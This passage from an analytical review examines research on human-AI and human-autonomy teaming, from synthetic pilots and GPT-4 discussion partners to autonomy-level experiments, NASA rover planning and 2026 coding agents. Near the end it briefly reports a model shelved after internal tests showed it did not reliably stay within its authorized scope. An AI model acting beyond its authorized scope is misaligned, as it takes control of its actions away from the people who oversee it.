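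The message templates may also have had an effect. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* compares the navigators' messages across several of these experiments. In the main one, navigators copied the examples in their instructions and kept to them, even when their pilot was human. The paper suggests that this rigidity may have kept even the all-human teams from improving. Human teams in the two earlier experiments, which had no templates, improved from mission to mission. Some of the rigidity that seems to come from working with the machine may therefore come from the templates, which were used because the machine understood language poorly.

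Surprises seem to be especially difficult for human-autonomy teams. The review *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* reports that these teams score significantly lower than human teams on coordinated awareness of unexpected events and struggle to reorganize when something new happens. It attributes this to machines that neither anticipate nor coordinate. Its evidence also comes from remotely piloted aircraft, so it overlaps with Cooke's research and is not fully independent. In the 2016 data, teams with the synthetic pilot overcame fewer roadblocks than novice teams, but the difference was not significant.

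### What a good coordinator did for the team

The teams with the experimenter did best on every measure in the table. Their odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times those of the novice teams and seven times those of the teams with the synthetic pilot. They also improved over the day, although nobody gave the navigator and photographer any extra instruction. Cooke and colleagues think the pilot trained them implicitly by asking for information and supplying it when it was useful. Here too the others picked up the pilot's habits, which in this case were good.

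The pilot who coached the teams in this study was a human experimenter, though the National Academies report mistakenly credits the coaching effect to a synthetic teammate. The researchers suggest only that a synthetic teammate with the same habits could speed up the training of human teams. The report also cites a 2017 study by Hinski, in which similar coaching improved teamwork in mock resuscitations. These results show that one member who coordinates well can improve a team, but whether a machine can do this has yet to be tested.

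The experimenter was also better at flying, scoring 854 to the novices' 765. The experiment had no equally experienced pilot working without a script, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from coordination. The teamwork ratings add only a little evidence, because the raters were themselves experimenters and their agreement was no more than fair.

The script could be added to the machine as a rule that tells the pilot to report its altitude before each target. Such a rule would be easy to write and might work well on this task, since every target needs the same exchange. But the National Academies committee doubts that such rules would help much in general. It argues that coordinating as well as a good basketball team would require a very deep model of each human member, including how that person varies from day to day, and it calls this "likely an optimistic goal".

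In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues (2021) returned to the aircraft task to study how trust relates to information that a teammate volunteers in advance. Their "AI" pilot was a person working with the experimenters. Studies with a hidden human operator, known as "Wizard of Oz" studies, let researchers examine how people would respond to a machine that anticipates their needs before anyone has built one, but they cannot show how well an actual machine would perform.

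### The field before language models

By 2020 there was enough research of this kind for a broad review. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2020), led by the psychologist Thomas O'Neill with Schelble, Barron and colleagues, found 76 articles that met its criteria. O'Neill has said that the literature seemed scattered, with terms mixed up and no common standard for what counted as a human-autonomy team. Besides the usual features of a team, the reviewers required at least one autonomous agent with a unique role and a significant degree of agency.

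The studies examined the agents' characteristics, the make-up of the team, the task, differences between individuals, training and communication. Schelble and colleagues found clear and consistent results in some of these areas, but called especially for research on the mechanisms by which these factors affect a team's results. Experimenters could often show that one kind of team did better than another, but couldn't explain why.

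Nathan McNeese, who co-wrote the review and had worked on the synthetic pilot, summarizes what was known about performance in a set of slides, *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*. He writes that teams that include machines generally perform worse than all-human teams, mainly because the machines weren't designed to behave as team members. There are exceptions, including a 2021 experiment in which mixed teams beat human ones, and the outcome depends heavily on the task. He also reports that agents with more autonomy tended to produce better results, but another review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, finds that more autonomy can help or harm, depending on how people and machines share control and whether the people can still keep track of the work.

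McNeese's explanation for the lag fits the aircraft experiment only if "designed" means more than a general intention. The synthetic pilot's developers planned a team role for it from the beginning, studied human crews and gave the model a component for managing dialogue. It still lacked a particular ability that their general effort on teamwork had not supplied.

### Language models join the group

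Large language models removed the need for message templates, which let Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025) put an AI member into ordinary student discussions in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*. Teams imagined that they had crash-landed on the moon or in a frozen wilderness, and had 20 minutes to rank 15 salvaged items by importance for survival. Of the 74 teams, half consisted of three students and half of two students and an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4. In all, 179 students took part.

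The agent was a general-purpose model that the researchers prompted to build on others' ideas, share insights, be friendly and empathetic, and adapt to the tone of the conversation. They also gave it a memory that summarized earlier exchanges, but no other training in teamwork.

Choi and colleagues analysed the conversations with two programs, one that counts words in categories such as leadership, politeness and reasoning, and one that tracks how each contribution relates to what came before. The agent was told to write short, natural replies. It sent about as many messages as the students, but its messages were nearly three times as long. It used more leadership and planning language than the students, said "we" more than twice as often, and used far fewer polite expressions such as "please". Its messages also repeated more of what had already come up and contained less new information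 for their length.

Students who worked with the agent used more social language than those in all-human teams, which the researchers take as a sign that they moved into the social role while the agent ran the discussion. These students seem to have specialized in what the agent did badly, whereas the people in the aircraft experiment reportedly came to resemble their machine partner.

The study examined how the groups talked, not whether they produced better rankings, so an overbearing agent may still have helped them reach good answers. Choi and colleagues argue that adding an AI teammate is not enough and that its design matters more. Their results are consistent with this, but they tested only one design. The results do show that telling a model to act like a good teammate does not reliably make it one. The synthetic pilot volunteered too little information and GPT-4 wrote too much, so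 in both cases the machine's messages were poorly matched to what its partners needed to hear. The pairs of coding agents in CooperBench had a similar problem with repetitive status updates.

A field experiment from the same year looks much more favourable. For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) asked 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to develop new product ideas. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Half of each group could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4. Expert judges then rated the proposals. The baseline is the average for people who worked alone without AI:

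| | Gain in quality over the baseline, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 |
| Individual with AI | 0.37 |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 |

A person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Adding a human colleague to a person with AI improved results by almost nothing on average, though pairs with AI produced more of the very best proposals. AI also seems to have supplied some of the expertise a colleague would have brought. Without it, technical staff favoured technical ideas and commercial staff favoured commercial ones, but both groups made more balanced proposals when they used it.

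The assistant was an ordinary chatbot, and participants received some training in how to prompt it. It had no role of its own or responsibility to keep anyone informed, and it answered only when asked. The paper's title calls it a "teammate" because it could replace the benefits of having one, and Shneiderman could fairly claim the result as a success for a supertool. The experiment shows that a machine may not need to coordinate much to be very useful for writing a proposal, but it does not show that machines coordinate well.

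### Worse than the better of the two

The strongest evidence against combining people and AI is in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

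In two experiments, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but only one of the teams also did better than the AI alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent.

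These examples reflect a general pattern in which combinations of people and AI tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. The losses came mainly in decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis or a label. Tasks that involved creating something showed more promise, but far fewer experiments had tested them. The Procter & Gamble result is consistent with this pattern, although that experiment did not include AI working alone.

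Most of the AI in these experiments was much weaker than current systems, so the average is out of date. An updated average would not necessarily favour combinations of people and AI. If the pattern still holds, better AI will more often be the stronger partner, and people who overrule it will more often make the result worse.

Critics can read the meta-analysis as evidence that teaming fails, because if adding a person makes the stronger party worse, that party should do the job alone. Defenders can reply that hardly anybody had designed these systems to work with people. In the typical experiment, the AI shows a recommendation, and the person accepts or rejects it. The person cannot see how the AI reached its answer, correct part of it, or tell it something it doesn't know. Even when the task is to classify a picture of a bird, the two are still left with the old choice between "either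 you do it or I'll do it".

Each side is partly right. The meta-analysis is good evidence about advice that people can accept or reject, and a company that plans to add a human reviewer to an accurate classifier should take it seriously. It is weaker evidence about teams, because comparing a team with the better of its two parties makes sense only when either party could do the whole job alone. Neither the synthetic pilot nor its human partners could photograph a target without the others, so Cooke and her co-authors compared their machine with a human in the same role.

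The defenders' reply also has a weakness. It attributes the losses to something the systems lacked. Confirming this would require adding what was missing and finding that the losses disappear. If every failure counts as a failure to design for teaming, no result could count against the idea.

### How many of the experiments studied a team

A classification of the research gives the defenders' reply some support. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, searched for papers dated before April 2025 that used the term "human-AI team" in their title or keywords. They excluded many that used it only for the performance of a system that included people and AI, without describing the arrangement further. They sorted the remaining 54 experiments, from 53 papers, by features that psychologists use to describe human teams, such as who leads, who talks to whom, and whether members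 could swap roles.

Five types accounted for 42 of the experiments:

| Type | Experiments | How the members work |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | The AI does its part, usually a recommendation, and one person then decides |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles work closely together |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person and one AI go back and forth, and typically neither can do the job alone |
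| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI share the same role |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members share the same role |

Hughes and Habli then compared these types with the field's usual definition, under which an AI team member has unique capabilities and people see it as a teammate. They could not say what made the AI in the largest group more than a simple tool, since the person keeps control throughout and could do the task without it. The two "equanimity" types do not meet the definition because the AI's contribution is not unique if the members can swap roles. By this standard, 25 of the 54 experiments, or 46 percent, would not count as studies of human-AI teams.

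Nearly half of the experiments fall outside the definition, which is a serious problem for a research field, although just over half do qualify. The figure also depends on how strictly the definition is read. Two strikers on a football team can swap positions and still be teammates, so excluding every pair with interchangeable roles seems too strict. Excluding only the experiments with assistants would remove 18, or a third of the total.

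The count also leaves out much of the defenders' own work, because the search required the words "human-AI team" and could miss papers on "human-autonomy" or "human-agent" teaming, the terms that Cooke's group and many roboticists prefer. It does include a couple of experiments on aerial reconnaissance, which belong to the second type, where members with different roles depend on one another. One of the two researchers coded all the experiments, and another reader might have classified some of them differently.

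Hughes and Habli also point out that the definition, which comes from research on human teams, could be read broadly enough to include a car, an automatic light or a calculator, since all of these are in some way interdependent with their users. A better search would not solve this problem. They question whether it is helpful to describe machines this way, and they suspect that psychology alone cannot settle what separates a teammate from a tool.

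The classification matters most to people applying these results. An experiment on when people should accept an AI's label for a photograph can help the designer of a medical screening program, but it offers little guidance to someone building a synthetic pilot, who needs to know when the team's photographer will want the altitude.

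## Why more autonomy is said to need more teaming design

The synthetic pilot coordinated badly partly because it was a limited machine, but defenders of designing machines as team players expect more capable machines to need more help with teamwork. Johnson and Vera wrote that more intelligent capabilities "inevitably require correlated teaming capability enhancements", and that machines usually become harder to use as they get smarter.

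### The argument

The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People give a more capable machine harder work, with more at stake.
2. People still set its goals, deal with situations it cannot handle and answer for the results.
3. People and the machine therefore go on depending on each other, in ways that are harder to manage than before.
4. They can manage these dependencies well only if designers have built in the means.
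5. More autonomous machines therefore need more design for teamwork.

The steps come from the *Seven Deadly Myths* article by Bradshaw and colleagues, Johnson and Vera's paper, and work by Johnson, Micael Vignati and Daniel Duran.

The claim about harder work rests on what Woods and Erik Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems, which holds that organizations run every system at its capacity. When a new machine saves effort, organizations use the saving to do more or to work faster, so the operator's workload rarely falls.

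Johnson and Vera support the claim that people stay involved mainly with the example of airliners. An airliner can fly most of a route without help and sometimes land itself, but the pilots decide on the flight plan, judge whether an automatic landing is appropriate and talk to air traffic control. In a 2013 study of flight deck automation, pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. Johnson and Vera estimate that if even one in ten thousand of those situations could have become an accident, there would be airliner accidents every day. Statistics attributing over 80 percent of accidents to people don't count the accidents people prevented. But the study relied on pilots' own reports, and Johnson and Vera don't say how many of these situations a better autopilot could have handled.

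Armed Forces Journal's *The autonomy paradox* (2011) also points out that a commander who hands a decision to a machine remains responsible for the result. Armed forces could easily automate the launch of nuclear weapons at chosen targets, but they don't, because an error would have unacceptable consequences.

The dependencies become harder to manage because people can no longer easily tell what the machine is doing. A machine that waits for an instruction at every step is tiresome to operate but easy to follow, since the operator has just told it what to do. Once it makes its own decisions, the operator can no longer infer its actions from her commands. Bradshaw and colleagues regard this as the typical problem of machines that are both highly self-sufficient and highly self-directed. Matching a machine's freedom to its competence prevents people from trusting it too much or using it too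 little, but doesn't help them understand the machine.

NASA avoided the problem on its early Mars rovers by leaving much of their autonomy unused. A sizeable team of engineers directed the rovers in detail because a failure would have been so expensive. Shneiderman admires the rovers, but Bradshaw and colleagues treat the early ones as a case of people relying on a machine less than its abilities allowed.

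### The planner that engineers called "the blender"

The rovers are also the best example for the step about design. In 2002, NASA's Ames Research Center added an optimizing scheduler to the software that engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used to plan a rover's day. An engineer typically entered 500 to 700 activities and a similar number of constraints, then pressed a button marked "Plan All". The scheduler produced a plan that fitted in as much science as the rover's resources allowed.

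Johnson and Vera report that the mission almost dropped the system before the rovers landed. To the engineers, the optimizer had scrambled everything, so they called the system "the blender". They could hardly check the plan or change it. The scientists also had requirements they could not express as constraints, so the optimal plan by the software's criteria was not always the one they wanted.

The engineers asked for a way to pin activities in place, and the developers added one. Specialists in human-computer interaction then watched the engineers at work and concluded that pinning was the wrong solution, because the engineers wanted it only to stop the software from moving everything around. The specialists worked with the AI developers on a new algorithm that kept activities as close as possible to where people had placed them while still optimizing the whole plan. With it, the engineers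 made plans much faster than expected, and NASA went on to use the system for later Mars missions and for planning astronauts' work on the International Space Station.

The scheduler did better taskwork than an engineer placing activities by hand, and this created the difficulty, because the people who had to approve the plan had not made it. A new display would not have helped much, since the algorithm did not take the engineers' earlier decisions into account. Vera is not neutral, because he led the development of mission software for these rovers, among other NASA projects. Still, the case includes the same system before and after designers changed how it worked with people, which many cases in this literature do not.

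### Seven myths

Bradshaw and colleagues wrote their article in response to a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The board had told the department to abandon its debate over how to define levels of autonomy. The article lists seven beliefs that its authors consider false and harmful:

1. Autonomy is a single quantity.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning the development of machines.
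3. Autonomy is a component that engineers can add to a system.
4. "Autonomous systems" are autonomous.
5. Full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to collaborate.
6. More autonomous machines simply replace or multiply human ability.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

Calling the fourth belief a myth makes the practical point that how self-sufficient a machine or a person is always depends on the situation. A thermostat needs no help with its narrow job until somebody takes it to Antarctica or its calibration drifts. A Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous, yet he relies on his team, and the team relies on the rest of the Navy. A buyer who hears only that a system is "autonomous" may not ask which situations its designers had in mind.

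The sixth belief is Christoffersen and Woods's substitution myth. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that people find it convincing because they usually watch the work from outside. They see someone with a machine finish faster than someone without one and conclude that the machine has multiplied the person's ability. But for the person doing the work, the task has changed. Writing an essay on a computer is in some respects faster than writing it in pencil, but it requires different skills and stops when the power fails.

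The article supports this with a comparison from a 1997 chapter by Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings. These are some of its entries in shortened form:

| What buyers expect from automation | What people experience |
|---|---|
| It takes work off people's hands | People get new mental work, often at the wrong times |
| It directs people's attention to the right answer | People have more activities to keep track of |
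| People need to know less | People need new knowledge, and may lack the context to make decisions |
| It makes the system more flexible | Extra options and modes bring new kinds of error |
| People make fewer errors | People and machines make new errors in coordinating |

The comparison doesn't show how often any of this happens or how large the effects are. It also isn't enough to support the argument, because automation can change people's work without adding to it, for example by replacing twenty small chores with one moderately difficult decision. Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing human involvement makes sense for some jobs, including some in manufacturing.

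### The autonomy paradox

Johnson and Vera describe the autonomy paradox as the US Department of Defense's experience that investing in autonomy raised operating costs instead of lowering them. The Armed Forces Journal article they cite makes a different claim, that systems designed to reduce the need for human operators require more people to support them. The article gives no cost figures.

Its main example is the unmanned aircraft. Nobody is on board, but several shifts of operators, maintainers and intelligence analysts on the ground have to keep it flying and interpret what its cameras record. Defense Media Network repeats a 2011 figure from *The Economist* that each Reaper drone took more than 80 people to keep in the air.

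This is weak evidence about autonomy. Crewed aircraft also need mechanics, and if they carry cameras, someone has to study the pictures. Neither source compares the Reaper's 80 people with the number needed to get the same hours of surveillance from crewed aircraft, which would be the fair comparison. The drones of the time also had little autonomy. Pilots flew them from ground stations, and the Armed Forces Journal article says that people still controlled the vast majority of the military's robots.

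The article offers a better explanation in a rule it quotes from Robin Murphy, a computer scientist who studied robots in search and rescue. She holds that any deployed robot will be less autonomous than its designers planned, and that this creates or worsens a shortage of ways for people to coordinate with it. Designers who expect a robot to manage alone have no reason to build the controls that people will want when it gets stuck. The extra work arises because the robot is less autonomous than planned, and it would disappear if the robot became as capable as promised. It is therefore not evidence that greater capability itself creates a need for teamwork.

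The US Navy's littoral combat ship is a stronger example, because the automation did what its makers promised. Its designers wanted ships that could largely sail themselves, leaving a small crew free to work on the mission. According to Johnson and Vera, the ship sailed with about 55 people, close to the target of 45 and about a third of the crew of a slightly larger frigate. But the crew trained for 18 months instead of six. Their average age was 30, compared with 21 on other Navy ships, and the ship had no place for the junior sailors who make up much of an ordinary crew. The ship could also achieve only about a third of a frigate's mission goals.

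A crew of 55 that trains for 18 months spends 990 sailor-months on training, the same as a frigate's crew of 165 that trains for six months. The ship achieved a third as much as a frigate with a third as many people, so the Navy got about the same output per sailor for about the same total training, but from more experienced people. On these numbers, the automation made matters no worse and not much better, whereas the paradox would predict that it made them worse.

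Johnson and Vera blame designers who did not think through how the crew's roles would change. They concede they had no data on how much effort the designers put into teamwork, and only assume it was small.

### Blocks World for Teams

The ship and drone examples don't show the effect of autonomy alone, because too much else about those systems was new. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, used a simple computer game to try to isolate this effect. They predicted that a more autonomous partner would take less work to manage but be harder to follow, and that beyond some point the difficulty of following it would cancel out the benefit of the reduced work.

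It was the same search for coloured blocks as in the group's pilot study of human teams, except that each person played with a software agent and could not talk to it freely. The experimenters gave the agent four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the person does | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orders every single action, such as entering a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Makes all the decisions, but with commands that combine several actions | Nothing |
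| 3 | Tells the agent to find or deliver a particular colour | Which room to search |
| 4 | Tells the agent to achieve the goal | Everything, including which block to fetch next |

Johnson and colleagues excluded two other explanations. The agent never made a mistake and remembered everything it had seen, so people could not do badly by trusting it too much. At the higher levels of autonomy, people could use only the higher-level commands, so they could not waste the agent's ability by steering it step by step. The agent reported when it had finished a task and gave no other information.

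Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology, aged 19 to 39, played one round at each level after training. They then ranked the four agents by how demanding each was to work with and by how well they could understand what it was doing and predict what it would do next.

As predicted, the agent became less demanding but harder to follow with each level of autonomy. People also gave it fewer commands. The differences in the rankings were statistically significant, with test values of 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for awareness, well above the threshold of 7.8.

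The results for performance are much less clear. The average time to finish was longer at level 4, as predicted, but the differences among the levels were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues think that random variation hid the effect. Times varied by about 160 seconds between runs, while a typical mistake, such as fetching a block that the partner was already carrying, added about 30 seconds.

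They also report that 83 percent of the participants, 20 of 24, were fastest at a level other than 4. This is weak support, because chance alone could easily produce it. If the four levels did not really differ, we would expect 75 percent, or 18 participants, to be fastest at another level, and a count of 20 or more would occur about a quarter of the time.

The mistakes are more informative. The person and the agent were both holding blocks of the same colour almost only at level 4, and the agent got in the person's way at the door of a room far more often at that level than at any other. Players lost only ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them at level 4 and three at level 1, which is too few to conclude much. The agent also spent less time idle as its autonomy rose, but the teams did not finish significantly sooner.

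People's opinions did reverse. Sixty-three percent thought they had performed best with the level 3 agent, and 17 percent with the level 4 agent. People also preferred to play with the level 3 agent again, and this preference was statistically significant. Their reasons included that it was predictable and that it was "automatic, but still have control". One person called it the cleverest, although the level 4 agent could do more.

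Workload kept falling up to the highest level of autonomy, but participants liked that level less and some kinds of mistake got worse. It is uncertain whether the team also became slower. Discussing the experiment later in *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that all systems that neglect interdependence will have a similar turning point. One simple game with 24 students cannot establish that, especially since its main measure of performance showed no reliable turning point.

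None of the four agents told its partner what it was about to do. The experiment therefore shows what happens when autonomy rises without support for coordination, but not whether adding that support would have helped. A fifth condition could have tested this by having the fully autonomous level 4 agent send short messages such as "I'm fetching the red block". Such messages probably would have removed most of the duplicated work, in which case the agent needed only a modest amount of extra teaming design.

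### How often, how hard and how costly

That missing message raises the question of what is supposed to increase with autonomy, which the argument leaves vague. People may have to interact with the machine more often, each exchange may take more effort, or a failed exchange may have worse consequences. One of these can rise while another falls. In the block game, for example, people gave the level 4 agent hardly any commands but had more trouble following it.

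The total cost of coordinating can be written as

C = n × (e + p × f)

where n is the number of exchanges, e is the effort each one takes, p is the chance that it goes wrong and f is the cost when it does.

In an invented example, one coding agent asks its user a question every ten minutes, or 48 times in an eight-hour day. Each exchange takes a minute, and one in twelve leads to a misunderstanding that takes ten minutes to repair. Coordination then takes 48 minutes of exchanges and 40 minutes of repairs, or 88 minutes a day. A more capable agent reports only twice a day, but each report takes half an hour to review, and one review in four misses a serious error that takes four hours to repair. Coordination then takes an hour of reviews and, on average, two hours of repairs, or 180 minutes a day.

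The second agent interrupts its user far less often but takes up twice as much of her time. She would also gain more from better communication with it. Halving the rate of misunderstandings would save her 20 minutes a day with the first agent and an hour with the second. This is the best version of the researchers' case because it explains why a machine that needs attention less often might warrant more careful teaming design.

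The example also shows when the argument would fail. If only one review in 40 missed a serious error, the second agent would take up 72 minutes a day, less than the first, even if each error still took up just as much time. And if it got four times as much work done, it would take up less time per task than the first even at 180 minutes a day. The argument therefore depends on the machine's reliability not improving faster than the stakes rise.

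One bad exchange between a ship's crew and its combat system can outweigh thousands of uneventful ones. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to an article in Armed Forces Journal, the ship's Aegis combat system identified the airliner as a fighter, and the tired crew were reluctant to override it despite contradictory data. The article acknowledges that opinions differ on whether the people or the computer were at fault.

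### AI agents in 2026

AI agents are a good test of the argument because their autonomy has risen quickly. METR, an organisation that measures how well AI agents work alone, tracks the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although METR later found a problem in its method that had inflated recent values by up to 20 percent.

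Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. This supports the claim that dependencies remain as tasks get longer. The figure covers only successes, so it leaves out the tasks that nobody could rescue. But it doesn't measure how often people intervened in each task or how hard it was, and the rest of the successes needed no intervention.

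Checking finished work has also become a constraint. A study of 802 developers (He et al., 2026) identified review as the bottleneck. The argument predicts this, but a bottleneck can also appear without any single review becoming harder. If agents write three times as much code and people review it at the same speed as before, unreviewed code will pile up. The finding shows that review limits output, but not whether each review takes more effort.

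A similar caution applies to Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose research MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly. At the upper end, this means more than twice as much coding activity for each release. Much of the gain disappears between writing the code and publishing it. Review or deciding what to build could be limiting releases, or much of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. Better teaming design would help with the first two but do little about the third.

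The most striking evidence against the argument comes from Jarred Sumner (2026), who reported that one engineer supervised the port of 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Porting means moving a program to another language or platform. To read almost 49,000 lines a day, someone working ten hours a day would have had to read more than a line every second, so the supervision must have consisted mostly of something other than reading the code.

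The agents did a large amount of autonomous work with very little human attention, which contradicts the claim that more autonomy always means more interaction. But a port is unusually easy to supervise. The old program already defines what the new one should do, so the engineer and the agents hardly need to discuss the goal, and they can compare the two programs to find mistakes. Someone who asks an agent to design a new product has no such reference. The example suggests that the need for teamwork depends on how easily people can specify and check the work, perhaps more than on how autonomous the agent is.

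This evidence suggests that people interact with agents less often for a given amount of work. An agent that works for hours at a time does not ask for approval every few minutes, and one engineer could not have supervised the port if it had. The total time people spend on agents may still rise because they give agents so much more to do, which would be an example of the law of stretched systems.

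Each exchange probably also takes more effort than it used to. Reviewing the result of six hours' work is harder than approving a single edit, and the reviewer has not seen the steps that led to it. None of these findings measures that effort directly. Measuring it would require timing reviews of comparable changes as agents become more capable, and counting the errors reviewers miss.

Greater autonomy most clearly increases the harm a failure can do, although this too is partly an inference. A misunderstanding wastes ten minutes of the user's time on a ten-minute task, but at the start of a day-long task it can waste the whole day and may stay hidden until the end. METR's measure uses a 50% success rate, so an agent that reaches a given task length still fails about half the time at that length, and someone has to check each result. As agents gain access to more systems, they can also do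 more damage outside the task itself.

### Whether the need is inevitable

The test case Johnson and Vera chose shows why "inevitably" is too strong. In 2019 they compared two car makers, Tesla and Waymo. Tesla's cars helped the driver, with settings for following distance and warnings when the driver let go of the wheel. Waymo had decided to remove the driver, and in Johnson and Vera's view its car had little teaming intelligence because it treated people as passive passengers. They considered it significant that Tesla had been selling cars for years while Waymo still had no commercial product. They also noted that the best test cars needed a safety driver to prevent an accident about once every 50,000 miles.

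Waymo has since carried paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Passengers do little more than choose a destination, so most of the teamwork between driver and car that Johnson and Vera admired at Tesla became unnecessary. Some coordination moved to remote employees, who can advise a car when its software can't resolve a situation. Those exchanges need careful design, but the whole system needs much less teaming design than one in which every car has a driver who must be ready to take over.

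Human responsibility creates a need for teamwork only when the responsible person can't be sure what the machine will do and could improve the result by stepping in. People in charge of coding agents are in that position today, as were the engineers who had to approve the rover's plan. The manufacturer of a lift is also responsible for its safety, but passengers coordinate with the lift only by pressing a button. Inspections and an emergency stop are enough, because everyone knows what the lift will do and nobody wants anything complicated from it.

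If people were no longer accountable for some kind of work, they would lose their strongest reason to supervise it. For example, a company might let agents maintain a small internal program that nobody inspects, and replace the program whenever it breaks. Someone would still have to explain what the program is for, and might have useful information to offer while the agents work. The remaining interdependence would be opportunistic, and a designer could reasonably decide that supporting it isn't worth the effort.

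The conclusion therefore holds when people are still responsible for the result or want something particular from it, when they cannot easily check the work by other means, and when the machine's failures become more harmful at least as fast as they become rarer. Much of the important work people now give to AI agents meets these conditions. For such work, the argument gives designers good reason to spend more effort on a few critical exchanges, especially agreeing on the goal and reviewing the result, but little reason to add more exchanges.

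Someone who accepts all this can still choose to reduce the dependency instead of managing it better. A company can give an agent a narrower job, block its access to systems it doesn't need, and accept its work only after automatic tests. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). That decision can support the case for either better directability or tighter control.

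## Whether it matters to call the machine a teammate

An engineer can agree that machines should be observable, predictable and directable and still refuse to call one a teammate. Shneiderman rejects the term because he thinks it gives users a false idea of what the machine can do, blurs who is in control and who is responsible, and leads designers to imitate people. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who studied how people respond to computers and robots, raised another objection in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007). They doubted that machines have the qualities that make human teammates trust one another.

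The most detailed reply to Shneiderman is in *Human-AI Teaming*, a 2022 report by a National Academies committee. The committee defines a team by what its members do, so an AI system can belong to one if it has a role, works interdependently and has some autonomy. By this definition, a soldier's helmet and map are not teammates, however much he relies on them, nor do people who each report separately to the same officer form a team. The committee does not take membership to imply that a machine is humanlike, equal to the people on the team or outside their control.

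### What users expect of a teammate

Shneiderman asks whether designers can deliver the perfect teammate that the word suggests, or whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He expects words such as "supertool" and "active appliance" to convey the same helpfulness while giving designers more freedom in how to provide it.

The committee granted that current AI fell well short of an effective teammate. It defended the word as a goal for researchers and designers, who could work out what a good teammate must do and then try to build it. This defense doesn't address the effect on users, who have not read the committee's definition. A nurse whose hospital announces an "AI teammate" will base her expectations on what she knows of human colleagues.

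The definition is also hard to apply. The committee excludes the map partly because it has no shared understanding with the soldier. But the committee also says it is an open question how well people can team with AI that responds to their behaviour without understanding their minds. If shared understanding is necessary, the definition excludes much existing AI too.

An experiment can test whether calling a machine a teammate changes what people expect of it. In *What's in a Name?* (*Human Factors*, 2026), Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson measured how much of a mind people attribute to an AI, with questions about its agency (the ability to plan, reason and set goals) and conscious experience (feelings and sensations).

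They first surveyed 751 American employees who used AI at work at least once a week. Those who saw the AI more as a teammate also attributed more of a mind to it, but a survey can't show which belief came first. In an experiment, 485 students then imagined a person or an AI joining their team, described as either a "teammate" or a "support". On a seven-point scale, students rated the AI's agency 4.68 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called a support, a difference just short of statistical significance. The label hardly changed their ratings of the AI's conscious experience and had no significant effect on ratings of the human newcomer.

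A second experiment, with 505 students, used a sharper contrast, describing an AI as either a "tool" or a "teammate". Those who read "teammate" rated the AI higher on both agency and conscious experience. Shneiderman is therefore right that the word alone can make people attribute more to a machine. Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that a label matters more for an AI than for a person because people's assumptions about what an AI can do vary more.

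Companies that use the word presumably hope it will make employees more willing to work with the software. The second experiment also measured how useful the students expected the AI to be, how easy they thought it would be to interact with, and whether they intended to do so. The statistical model divided the effect of the word "teammate" into the part that came from seeing more agency in the AI and the part that remained:

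| Outcome | Effect through perceived agency | Remaining effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| Intention to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 | −0.22 |

The sums are approximate because they leave out any effect through perceived conscious experience. For two of the three outcomes, the overall relation between label and outcome was not statistically significant. An employer deciding what to call new software should care about the sum, which shows no benefit, although Harris-Watson and colleagues stress that the word can help acceptance by making the AI seem more capable of acting on its own.

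The researchers don't know what caused the negative part, which did not appear consistently in their other studies. One possibility is that people fear for their jobs. Harris-Watson says in Hoffa's *Teammate or tool?* that people usually react badly when she talks to them about AI teammates, because they worry about job security or feel devalued. Her team suggests "support" or "assistant" as safer words for today's systems.

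None of the students worked with an actual AI, so the experiments measured first impressions from a short description. The researchers acknowledge that the label's effect may be largest at this stage, since people adjust their opinions as they use a system. The experiments also measured willingness to work with the AI, and people can be willing to work with a machine that coordinates badly.

### Who answers for mistakes

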